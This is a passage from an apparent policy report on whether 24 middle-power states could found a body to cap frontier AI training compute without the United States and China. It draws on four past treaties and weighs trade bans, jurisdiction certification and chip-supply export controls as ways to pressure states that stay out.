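A halt delays AI progress by roughly as long as the best developer that keeps going lags behind the leader. Suppose American companies would reach a certain level of capability in January 2028 and Chinese companies in August. If the United States stays outside the agreement, the world reaches that level in January, whatever everyone else does. If the United States stops and China does not, the world reaches it in August, a delay of seven months.

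Finke's July 2026 workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the Chinese lag at around seven months. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which found that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14. Scher and colleagues expect that if both countries halted without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. The table combines these estimates.

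| States that have stopped | Who leads afterwards | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 | The United States | None |
| The 24 and China | The United States | None |
| The 24 and the United States | China | About 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| The 24, the United States and China | The next closest developer | Perhaps a couple of years |

The seven-month estimate may be out of date, because the models in Epoch AI's comparison run only to December 2025. Open-weight models have lagged closed ones by four months since January 2026, which suggests that the gap may have narrowed. That comparison isn't between countries, but several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a performance gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' best models. A percentage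 on a benchmark does not convert directly into months, so this is compatible with a lag of seven months or much less.

The calculation also assumes that the follower keeps pace after the leader stops. If Chinese companies could advance only half as fast without American models to learn from, they would need 14 months to reach the current frontier. They would need 62 months to reach the level American companies would have reached in two years, a delay of more than three years. Slowing the follower can therefore matter more than the original gap, and the members may be able to do this through their control over parts of the chip supply.

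There are also reasons to expect a shorter delay. Finke considers a state that was far behind and then obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre is expected to take 12 months to build, and the quickest frontier facility so far took about four. Better methods can also partly replace chips. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than xAI's Grok 3 about nine months after Grok 3 appeared, with an estimated one-eightieth of the training compute.

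Such improvements also make a fixed compute cap less effective over time. Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, or about 2 to 11 over seven months.

Once an outsider has trained a dangerous model, a training cap offers little further protection. Barnett points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. Other states could not confirm that the developer had deleted every copy, even if it had. Members would have to monitor the use of much smaller groups of chips, which is much harder than watching large training runs.

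### Can a coalition start without both leading states?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that the United States and China would "necessarily be key players" in any agreement to halt development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They believe a single project anywhere could cause human extinction, so a halt that leaves out one capable developer would fail at its main purpose.

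MIRI's researchers think an agreement could work without every state if the coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The United States and China hold most of the chips. They also have the influence to bring in others, since most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from one or both of them. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition that includes both could attract nearly all other states and suppress dangerous development in the few that refused.

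MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) also argues that threats might not deter governments and companies, since some may believe that winning the race would bring them unlimited power. A coalition would then have to make unsafe development physically impossible, which is hardly feasible without the states where most of the chips are. The essay cites two cases of rivals cooperating against a common danger: the Western Allies and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. It concedes that the threat from AI is less clear than an invading army, and not external in the same way. This seriously weakens the comparison, because the Soviet Union joined the Western Allies only after Germany had attacked it.

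The opposing case starts from what happens to middle powers if they wait. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* predicts that, if AI progress is fast, a race between superpowers will end in one of three ways: one of them gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, humans lose control of the technology, or a superpower that is falling behind starts a war. Middle powers have little chance of winning such a race, and none can stop it alone. They could ally with one superpower, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager", but that works only if the ally wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a major war. Even then, a middle power would have no recourse if the winner later ignored its sovereignty.

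For these reasons, the same authors have proposed a binding agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would use trade restrictions and escalating penalties, and the authors expect the pressure to grow as more states join. Eventually, each superpower might prefer joining to facing the coalition and the other superpower together. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, an essay from the Asia Research Institute at the National University of Singapore, similarly argues that it now falls to middle powers to build international safety frameworks because the two superpowers have chosen national advantage over cooperation.

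Both camps want the United States and China to join eventually, and neither claims that a cap among middle powers would slow the leading companies by itself. They disagree about what would make the two countries join. MIRI's researchers think leaders will act once they understand the danger, while the middle-power camp expects the superpowers to race unless other states make racing harmful to their interests.

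*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) gives some support to MIRI's expectation. It argues that a race would make war between great powers and loss of control more likely, and would undermine liberal democracy. It treats the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which each government prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3 to each government, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and restraint while the other races 0. A government that trusts its rival to hold back then does best by holding back too, unlike the fifth state in Barrett's model. If this is right, Washington and Beijing need reliable inspections more than penalties. Middle powers could provide some of the inspectors, which might be easier if they already had an organisation that trained them.

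The middle-power proposal deals better with the problem of time. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, classes a state's refusal to accept international verification as reversible, but considers it almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model. If states wait for the two leaders to change their minds, a compute limit may therefore no longer work by the time the leaders do. The members' bargaining power may not last either. Chatham House, the British think tank, recommends that middle powers make themselves indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML. But MIRI notes that China is trying to reproduce every step of that chain, although progress is slow.

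It is doubtful that enough governments would take the risk. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers don't appreciate how far and how fast AI is advancing, and so lack the political motivation to coordinate. A government that sees AI mainly as a way to raise productivity is unlikely to join a confrontation with Washington and Beijing. MIRI's plan faces a similar obstacle. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building.

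The 24 states can found a body before they settle this dispute. They could begin with risk assessment, market rules and limits on their own runs, all of which have some value without the two leaders. The text could include a worldwide cap that takes effect only when both leaders have joined. If the members also want to use pressure, they need to decide that openly at the start, because a government might accept inspections at home but refuse a trade conflict with the United States.

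### What restraint costs the members

Members that limit their own training runs while outsiders advance risk losing researchers, companies and influence. MIRI warns that even a few leading researchers moving abroad could make a large difference to a project there, because so few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Companies outside the agreement would avoid the cost of compliance and could undercut those inside, which would give firms in undecided countries a reason to lobby against joining.

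Monitoring outsiders costs money too. The burden is greatest at the beginning, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. It is heaviest for small states, because the expense is large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity. MIRI's researchers therefore want the United States and China to pay for much of the early monitoring. A body without those two countries would have to find the money elsewhere or accept weaker monitoring. It would also have to watch for members that secretly moved forbidden research to a non-member's territory.

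Loss of influence is harder to quantify. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and imagines the United States producing 99% of world output as a result. Its essay advises liberal middle powers to help the United States compete with China and to bargain for a share of the benefits. On this view, a compute body that annoyed Washington would waste its members' best asset. But the bargain depends on the United States keeping its promises after it no longer needs its allies. The middle-power work identifies this weakness in any such alliance.

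Middle powers also have less to give up than the leaders do. Brookings notes that no coalition of them could approach superpower spending on AI. A state with no realistic chance of training the leading model does not give up that chance by accepting a limit. A limit of 10^26 FLOP might affect almost none of the members' current developers, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP would be a considerable loss because it would stop companies from training models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, even for ordinary commercial uses.

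That cost would fall mainly on the few members with ambitious AI companies. Barrett's arithmetic shows how the others could share it. Suppose Britain has more to restrain, so its restraint costs 3 instead of 1 and gives every state 0.9 instead of 0.3. In a group of Britain and three ordinary members, each state receives 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.8. The ordinary members each pay 1, for a net gain of 0.8, while Britain pays 3, for a net loss of 1.2, so Britain would leave. If each ordinary member transferred 0.5 to Britain, all four would have a net gain of 0.3. The founding agreement would then need a compensation fund as well as a limit, and the members without AI companies would have to pay into it.

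## What happened when leading states stayed out of other treaties

Governments have concluded several treaties without the states whose conduct they most wanted to change. In the four cases below, the absent states have largely kept to a ban on nuclear tests, partly kept to a ban on landmines, and set their own policies on deep-sea mining and nuclear weapons. The founders of a compute body need to know why, because careful drafting can influence only some of the reasons.

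### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, military or civilian. Diplomats negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. The talks ended in August 1996 without agreement, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international medical movement against nuclear weapons. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote the following month.

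The nuclear test ban treaty has not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first. Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, describes them as the states that had nuclear technology during the negotiations. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine whose ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Of the 179 states that have ratified, only 35 are among the 44, and the other 144 ratifications don't count toward entry into force.

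The signatories still created a preparatory commission in November 1996, and a provisional secretariat in Vienna followed in 1997, according to Alnilin's *من سيكسر الصمت النووي؟*. The commission runs a worldwide network of stations that record shock waves in the ground, sea and air and test the air for radioactive material. Its head, Robert Floyd, says the network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world (WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026)). But the commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test until the treaty is in force.

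Most of the states that stayed out of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have stopped testing. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards. North Korea carried out six of the later tests, and India and Pakistan carried out the rest in 1998. None of the three has signed the treaty.

This restraint became less secure in late 2025, when the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". A Russian deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would test only if the United States did so first. Neither country was known to have carried out its threat by September 2026.

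The treaty is probably only part of the reason for the long pause in nuclear testing. The Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, closed in 1991 after 456 tests, and the United States has not tested since 1992, four years before the treaty opened for signature. The Soviet Union and the United States also had so much data from earlier explosions that another test was less useful to them than to a newcomer. Even so, the US Senate refused to approve the treaty in 1999. Alnilin reports that senators wanted to be sure the American arsenal would remain reliable, and that they doubted the treaty's monitoring. Floyd now hopes that China, Russia and the United States will ratify together, so that none of them has to risk going first.

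A compute body could copy the preparatory commission. The 24 states in the hypothetical example could train inspectors and build a register of chips while a worldwide cap was on hold until the United States and China joined. They could not copy the monitoring network, which detects the signals that nuclear explosions send across borders, because a training run in Texas produces nothing that a station in Japan could record. Even a satellite image of the data centre could not show whether its chips were training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

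### The landmine ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly survey by the campaign behind the treaty, counted 166 members and 31 states outside. Since then, five states have withdrawn and one has joined, leaving 162 members and 35 states outside.

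The members achieved a good deal without the three large powers. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, and 32 have cleared all known minefields from their territory. Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026) reports that casualties from mines and unexploded munitions fell from roughly 25,000 in 1999 to 3,300 in 2013, before new wars pushed them up to at least 6,929 in 2025. Clearing its own minefields benefits a member even if no other state does the same, so this part of the treaty never depended on the states that stayed out.

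Fifteen of the states outside the mine ban treaty produce antipersonnel mines or keep the option open, and Human Rights Watch names India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea as apparently producing or developing them. All five are at war or have a hostile neighbour across a land border. Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea have recently used mines. According to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, the campaign's 2026 report describes Ukraine's contamination with mines and other explosives as evidence of the most extensive mine use in decades.

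The United States behaved differently for about 20 years. According to Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'*, it last used antipersonnel mines in Afghanistan in 2002, and in 2022 President Biden announced that it would follow many of the treaty's provisions. Two years later he moved to allow their use in Ukraine, and in December 2025 the defence secretary signed a memo permitting them in any conflict. In March 2026, investigators found what appeared to be American mines near the Iranian city of Shiraz, but experts identified the ones in the photographs as antitank mines, which the treaty does not cover. A government outside a treaty can therefore restrain itself voluntarily for decades and then reverse that policy by memo.

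Some members have also left the Mine Ban Treaty, starting with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five said they were responding to the threat from Russia. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Polish officials have also raised the prospect of exporting mines to allies, so trade could return along with production.

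In UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, a senior member of the Polish parliament's defence commission explained the withdrawal. She said that almost three million mines had significantly delayed the Russian advance into Ukraine in 2022. She also said that a war would bring mines to Polish soil in any case, and that the only question was whether all of them would be Russian.

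A member at peace can leave on six months' notice, but the withdrawal of a member at war takes effect only after the war, so Ukraine could not leave the same way. In July 2025 the Ukrainian government declared that it would suspend the treaty instead, which Human Rights Watch considers unlawful. Ukraine formally remains a member but has continued to produce and use mines.

Poland's decision is probably a better guide for a compute body than American restraint after 2002. The United States could fight its wars then without antipersonnel mines. Governments that expect advanced AI to decide future conflicts will not see large training runs as dispensable, and a member that accepted a limit in calm times might leave once a rival's models appeared to threaten it. Simone Wisotzki of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt warns in Último Segundo that other members in extreme situations could follow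 the five European states out of the mine treaty.

### The International Seabed Authority

The seabed under international waters contains nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to control mining there, across about 54% of the world's ocean area. The United States objected to the original terms, and in 1994 the other governments rewrote them, largely to persuade it to join.

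The 1994 agreement removed the duty on mining companies to transfer technology to developing countries. It also gave the state with the largest economy, meaning the United States, the right to a seat on the Authority's Council, and it changed how the Council votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes the new system. The 36 seats fall into four groups, or chambers:

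| Chamber | Seats | No votes that block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Largest consumers of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Exporters of the same minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Developing states, including six with special interests | 24 | 13 |

A substantive decision needs two thirds of the votes cast in the Council, or 24 if every member votes, and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three large consumers can therefore block a measure that the other 33 members support. Decisions on sharing the proceeds of mining require consensus. These rules would have given a mineral-importing power with two allies in its chamber strong protection, but no veto of its own.

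The United States still did not join. Forethought suggests this was because it wanted weighted voting, but the author calls the note rough and says much of it came from conversations with language models. The explanation also fits poorly with President Clinton's government signing the 1994 agreement, which the Senate has never voted on. Concessions on voting can satisfy diplomats and still fail to win approval from a legislature that took no part in the negotiations. The same could happen to a compute body that redesigned its council to bring in the United States.

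For three decades, the American absence had little practical effect because nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially. The United States treated much of the convention as customary law, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026). The Authority, meanwhile, worked on mining rules that it has yet to complete. In early 2025, the Canadian firm The Metals Company turned to the US government for permission instead. A 1980 US law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license companies to explore and mine in international waters. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports that the US government regards such activity as a freedom of the high seas.

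The company's American subsidiary has applied for an exploration licence and a permit to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor, up from 25,000 in its first application for a mining permit (Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*). On 9 November 2026 it said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). NOAA has also certified the company's application to explore a second area of 122,000 square kilometres. Certification allows the agency to begin the environmental review but is not a licence, despite the headline in Investing News Network.

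Other firms are taking the same route. An application by Deep Sea Minerals Corp. passed an early stage of review in June, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026). Some of the resistance so far has come from within the United States. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that two conservation groups sued NOAA in September for certifying an application without publishing the supporting documents.

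This case is the closest parallel to an AI company that works under an outsider's licence. Canada belongs to the Authority, but a Canadian company could seek another regulator with only a subsidiary and a willing government elsewhere. In the 24-state example, if the members refuse the German developer's training run, the developer could form a company in Texas and train the model there. It would not need a licence, because the American government has ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. The founding agreement therefore has to state whether a member must control what its companies' foreign subsidiaries do.

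The members of a compute body would also have a weaker legal case. The Authority can argue that the nodules lie in an area no state owns, whereas a data centre in Texas is on American territory. A compute body might make decisions faster than the Authority. The Metals Company left a regulator that could not tell it what the mining rules would be. Developers would have less reason to look elsewhere if a compute body answered applications within weeks, though some would still go abroad if it quickly refused them.

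### The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021, bans developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. None of the 75 states that have joined has nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Twenty-six states that have signed but not ratified the treaty attended, along with 46 observers.

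Supporters do not expect the nuclear powers to join soon, but they hope to establish a *norm*, a shared expectation about how states should behave, that makes the weapons harder to defend in public. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that eliminating them is "the only guarantee they will never be used again" (allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026)). Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, claims that the treaty already influences states outside it. Around the time of the conference, the United Kingdom opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France extended compensation for victims. The timing is at best weak evidence of the treaty's influence, and neither measure affects the number of warheads.

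When the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was adopted in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement that a ban which ignored the reasons for nuclear deterrence could not eliminate a single weapon. They credited deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. Critics also object that the treaty puts pressure mainly on democracies, where campaigners can organise freely, and has much less effect on Russia, China or North Korea.

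So far, the arsenals support the critics' prediction. More than 12,000 warheads remain and the total is likely to rise, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. Supporters can answer that five years is a short time to judge a norm, and that the members have begun other work, such as a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with donors.

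A compute treaty could easily end up in the same position if it set its limit higher than any member's developers could reach. It might still help campaigners in the United States, but in that case its founders should budget for a small secretariat and a public campaign.

### Which conditions went with influence

The table compares the four treaties on conditions that might explain how outsiders behaved. The entries are judgements, and the last row applies the same conditions to training runs.

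| Activity | Can others see it? | Stigma | Value to outsiders | Need for members' markets | What outsiders did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Yes, from abroad | Strong | Modest for states with many past tests | Little | Nearly all stopped |
| Landmines | Usually, after use | Strong, now weaker in Europe | Low for the United States, high for states fighting on land | Little | The United States held back for about 20 years; Russia and Myanmar did not |
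| Seabed mining | Yes, applications are public | Disputed | High | Little so far | The United States began its own licensing |
| Nuclear weapons | Their existence is known | Rejected by their owners | Very high | Little | Kept their arsenals |
| Large training runs | The building, but hardly the run | Little so far | Very high | Considerable for chips | Unknown |

Low military value is the best-supported explanation for why some states outside the landmine treaty limited their use of mines. The United States and Russia both stayed out of the treaty and faced the same campaign against mines, but only Russia used them on a large scale. Their different battlefield needs explain this better than any clause in the treaty. The five European withdrawals also support this explanation, because the treaty had not changed when those governments decided that they needed mines.

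Monitoring a state outside a treaty helps only if exposure would embarrass that state. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network would expose a secret nuclear explosion, so a government that wants to be seen as responsible has reason to avoid one. The US government, by contrast, publishes its seabed mining applications because it regards the mining as legitimate. An American company that trained a model above the compute limit might likewise announce it publicly before inspectors could prove what it had done.

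Mines and nuclear tests had identifiable victims long before most governments accepted a ban. The public doesn't associate the number of calculations in a training run with harm in the same way. An accident might create that stigma, but a compute body can't plan on an accident. A drafter who wants stigma to help deter the prohibited training would probably do better to describe the danger in words and use the FLOP figure as the test for inspectors.

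Four treaties are too few to settle these questions. If each of the four conditions is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and four treaties can cover at most four of them. The sample also leaves out agreements that governments abandoned because a leading state refused to take part, which makes going ahead without one look more practical than it is. But governments usually go ahead only after persuasion has failed, so the states that stayed out of these treaties may be unusually stubborn. Where an outsider behaved well, it may have wanted to do so anyway, as the American halt to nuclear testing in 1992 suggests.

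The four treaties barely test whether dependence on members' markets influences an outsider's conduct. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals used trade rules to make access to its members' goods or customers depend on an outsider's conduct, but none of the four treaties did this. No group of non-nuclear states makes a component that the nuclear powers must buy for their warheads. The 24 states' place in the chip supply chain gives them a form of influence that the members of these treaties never had.

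## How members can put pressure on states that stay out

Nobody has tested whether middle powers can use the chip supply chain to change what a superpower does. *Challenges to Chokepoints* raises this problem for every "chokepoint" strategy, in which a country controls something the leading powers need and hopes they will respect its wishes as a result. In the best-known recent case, the pressure came from the superpower, when the US negotiated with the Dutch government from 2022 to 2024 over controls to stop ASML from selling some of its lithography machines to China.

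Members also have milder tools than export controls, and each depends on different states being members. The table lists them from mildest to most severe.

| Tool | Who must be a member | Outsiders it could plausibly move |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits for members only | A few states that can pay for them | Smaller states without their own AI industry |
| Import ban on outsiders' AI services | Large markets, in practice the whole EU | States whose AI companies depend on exports |
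| Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment | Every supplier of at least one essential input | Any state that needs more chips, after a delay |
| Sanctions | States with major banks and a large share of world trade | States with much smaller economies than the members' |

### Benefits for members only

Under MIRI's proposal, members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful AI, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford University's AI governance initiative, proposes that middle powers share computing infrastructure and pool their pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The resulting joint model could be worth more to a small state than a vote on a compute limit.

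A joint model would also have to obey the limit. If members cap their own runs at 10^25 FLOP and then find that a useful shared model needs 10^26, they will want an exemption, and outsiders will notice. The agreement should state in advance that joint projects go through the same approval as company projects.

These benefits would do little to attract the United States or China, which have far more computing power than the body could offer. The shared centre would also probably run on chips from American companies. Brookings notes that in 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China and later reversed the decision. It could change its rules just as quickly to delay chips for a centre it disliked.

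### Import bans and the Montreal Protocol

The usual model for penalising outsiders through trade is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. From 1990, members banned imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members, and later banned exports to them. They extended the import ban to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the protocol's limits. Every UN member state has since joined.

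It is hard to tell how much the trade bans contributed to this, because companies also found substitutes for the chemicals and a fund paid developing countries to switch. The United States, one of the largest producers, was also a member from the start and helped enforce the bans. A compute body would start without any of these advantages.

Barrett's model shows why the number of members matters. As before, a state that joins is 0.7 worse off than if it had stayed out. Suppose members ban trade with outsiders, and each side loses 0.05 for every trade relationship that ends. If 18 of the other 23 states are members, an undecided state loses 18 × 0.05 = 0.90 by staying out and 0.7 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.95 by joining, so it stays out. If 19 are members, it loses 0.95 by staying out and 0.90 by joining, so it joins, and the remaining states have even more reason to follow. With far fewer members, the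 same ban would give existing members a reason to leave.

A superpower would give up much more by joining than these identical states. If the United States lost 5 by joining, it would stay out even after all 24 members had cut their trade with it, because it would then lose only 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. Members would have to make its loss from each cut about four times as large, and would probably lose more themselves.

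An import ban on outsiders' AI services would also hurt the members' own businesses, since the leading models are American. In the 24-state example, Germany and the Netherlands could not impose such a ban by themselves, because the EU decides trade policy for all its members. The body would need the support of EU governments that had not joined it.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a trade rule specific to AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. It would certify whole jurisdictions and leave individual companies to national regulators. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export chips to those jurisdictions.

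The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise air safety, but other governments decide what to do about a bad result. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines if that country falls short of the standards. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they concede that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. In both systems, the threat of losing access to the American market helps persuade other countries to comply, and a compute body without the United States could not make that threat.

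A state might accept the standards but avoid the unpopular work of punishing others. Trager and colleagues would prevent this by making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A government that stopped enforcing them would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would continue unless members agreed to end it. But if a large market such as the EU left, every other member would lose trade by keeping the ban, which could lead more of them to leave.

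The standards that Trager and colleagues sketch require governments to license AI companies, large data centres and frontier models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP. The US government has ruled out mandatory licensing, so the United States could not obtain a certificate. A ban on every product with American AI in its supply chain would be so broad that it could keep a Japanese car out of Germany because an engineer had used an American model to design the brakes.

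A customs officer could not tell by looking at a car whether it was made using AI from a non-member state. Members of the Montreal Protocol had the same problem with products that were made using the banned chemicals but no longer contained them, and decided in 1993 that a ban on such goods was not feasible. The founders of a compute body would do better to restrict only AI services and models, which buyers can identify.

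Trade law is a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow measures that protect life and health or a state's essential security interests, unless they are disguised protectionism. Trager and colleagues expect a tribunal would ask how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive one would work. They think restrictions based on an agreed international standard would probably pass. Their argument is weaker for a standard that only 24 states have agreed to, and it would fail if those states banned an American model but allowed a German one trained with the same amount of compute.

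### Export controls and the supply chain

Export controls would affect the training of AI models more directly. The table shows the supply chain and gives market shares in words rather than numbers where they change from year to year. It draws mainly on MIRI's account, and the last column is a rough judgement.

| Input | Who supplies it | Control by the 24 states | When a refusal would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
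| Chip designs | American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority | None | Not applicable |
| Advanced processors | Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them | None without Taiwan | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate | Two of the three suppliers | Within months |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML of the Netherlands makes 100% | Complete, apart from American parts and rules | After years for machines, sooner for spare parts |
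| Light-sensitive chemicals and wafer-coating machines | Japanese companies lead both markets | Considerable | Within months, after factories use up their stocks |

To cut off one of these inputs, members need every important supplier of it. South Korea alone could not stop the sale of memory, because Micron would keep selling it. But complete control of a single input would eventually be enough, because a factory without lithography machines cannot make up for them with Korean memory or Japanese chemicals.

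Lithography is the only such input in the table, and withholding it would also take the longest to have an effect. ASML's machines are already running in factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. If the Dutch government stopped new sales, those factories would continue to produce chips, and the main effect would be on factories planned for later years. Withholding maintenance and spare parts would work faster, but it would also damage factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

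Restricting exports of Japanese chemicals could have a quicker effect. In 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three materials that chipmakers use. South Korean companies kept producing chips while they found other sources and developed some of their own, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. The case suggests that restrictions by even a strong chemical supplier can give a target more reason to find alternatives than to change its policy.

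### Taiwan and American rules

TSMC gives Taiwan the most valuable position in the supply chain, but Taiwan could not simply join a treaty open to "states". Taiwan already belongs to the WTO as a "separate customs territory", which doesn't require statehood, and to some fisheries organisations as a "fishing entity". A compute agreement could use similar wording. It could also certify Taiwan as a jurisdiction under the approach of Trager and colleagues, so that Taiwan would follow the trade rules without becoming a party.

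It is more doubtful that Taiwan's government would want this. Taiwan relies on American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks, and it would risk that help by withholding chips from American companies. The 24 states should therefore plan on TSMC continuing to supply the United States. They could still invite Taiwan to join milder measures, such as registering where chips go.

American rules also limit what the Netherlands and Japan can do. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, the US government claims control over some goods made in other countries with American technology, and Brookings notes that these include some chip-making equipment. The rules let Washington forbid a sale, but they can't force the Dutch company ASML to sell to an American factory. Washington could also ban exports of the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego for its most advanced machines, which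 would stop the company from finishing new ones for anyone. ASML also builds on early research by American government laboratories, but many of the original patents have probably expired, so the parts matter more today.

Using export controls to put pressure on states could also weaken the existing control regimes. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that the multilateral regimes for weapons-related goods apply to all countries equally and rest on shared security reasons. When governments use controls against particular states or purely for strategic gain, they weaken the legitimacy of the whole system. A compute body could avoid this by listing the conduct that leads to a refusal, such as training above the limit without inspection, instead of naming countries. It would then have to apply the rule to the United States as well as to China. If members enforced the rule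 only against China, it would change very little, because ASML's most advanced machines have never gone there, and it would look like support for the American side.

### The ControlAI proposal

The most complete plan for using these tools together is the binding agreement for middle powers, which dates from late 2025 and comes from the same team as *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*. Its measures are much harsher than anything in the existing AI treaties. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht attributes the plan to ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alex Amadori of ControlAI also says he and his colleagues wrote it.

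The drafters add their plan to a separate system of inspections, for which they suggest Articles IV to IX of the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Members would accept those inspections and press all other states to join. The agreement would take effect only when its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.

From then on, members would apply comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The drafters cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. The chemical weapons treaty bans trade in certain chemicals with states outside it, but the United States and China both belong to it and have an interest in the ban.

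A second set of measures would depend on what an outsider does. The agreement would define *red lines*, meaning kinds of AI research that are too dangerous outside the inspection system, and attach a penalty to each. As an outsider crossed more serious lines, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act simultaneously. The drafters reason that outsiders would know the penalty for each step beforehand, and that a superpower that wanted to retaliate would have to spread its retaliation across the whole group.

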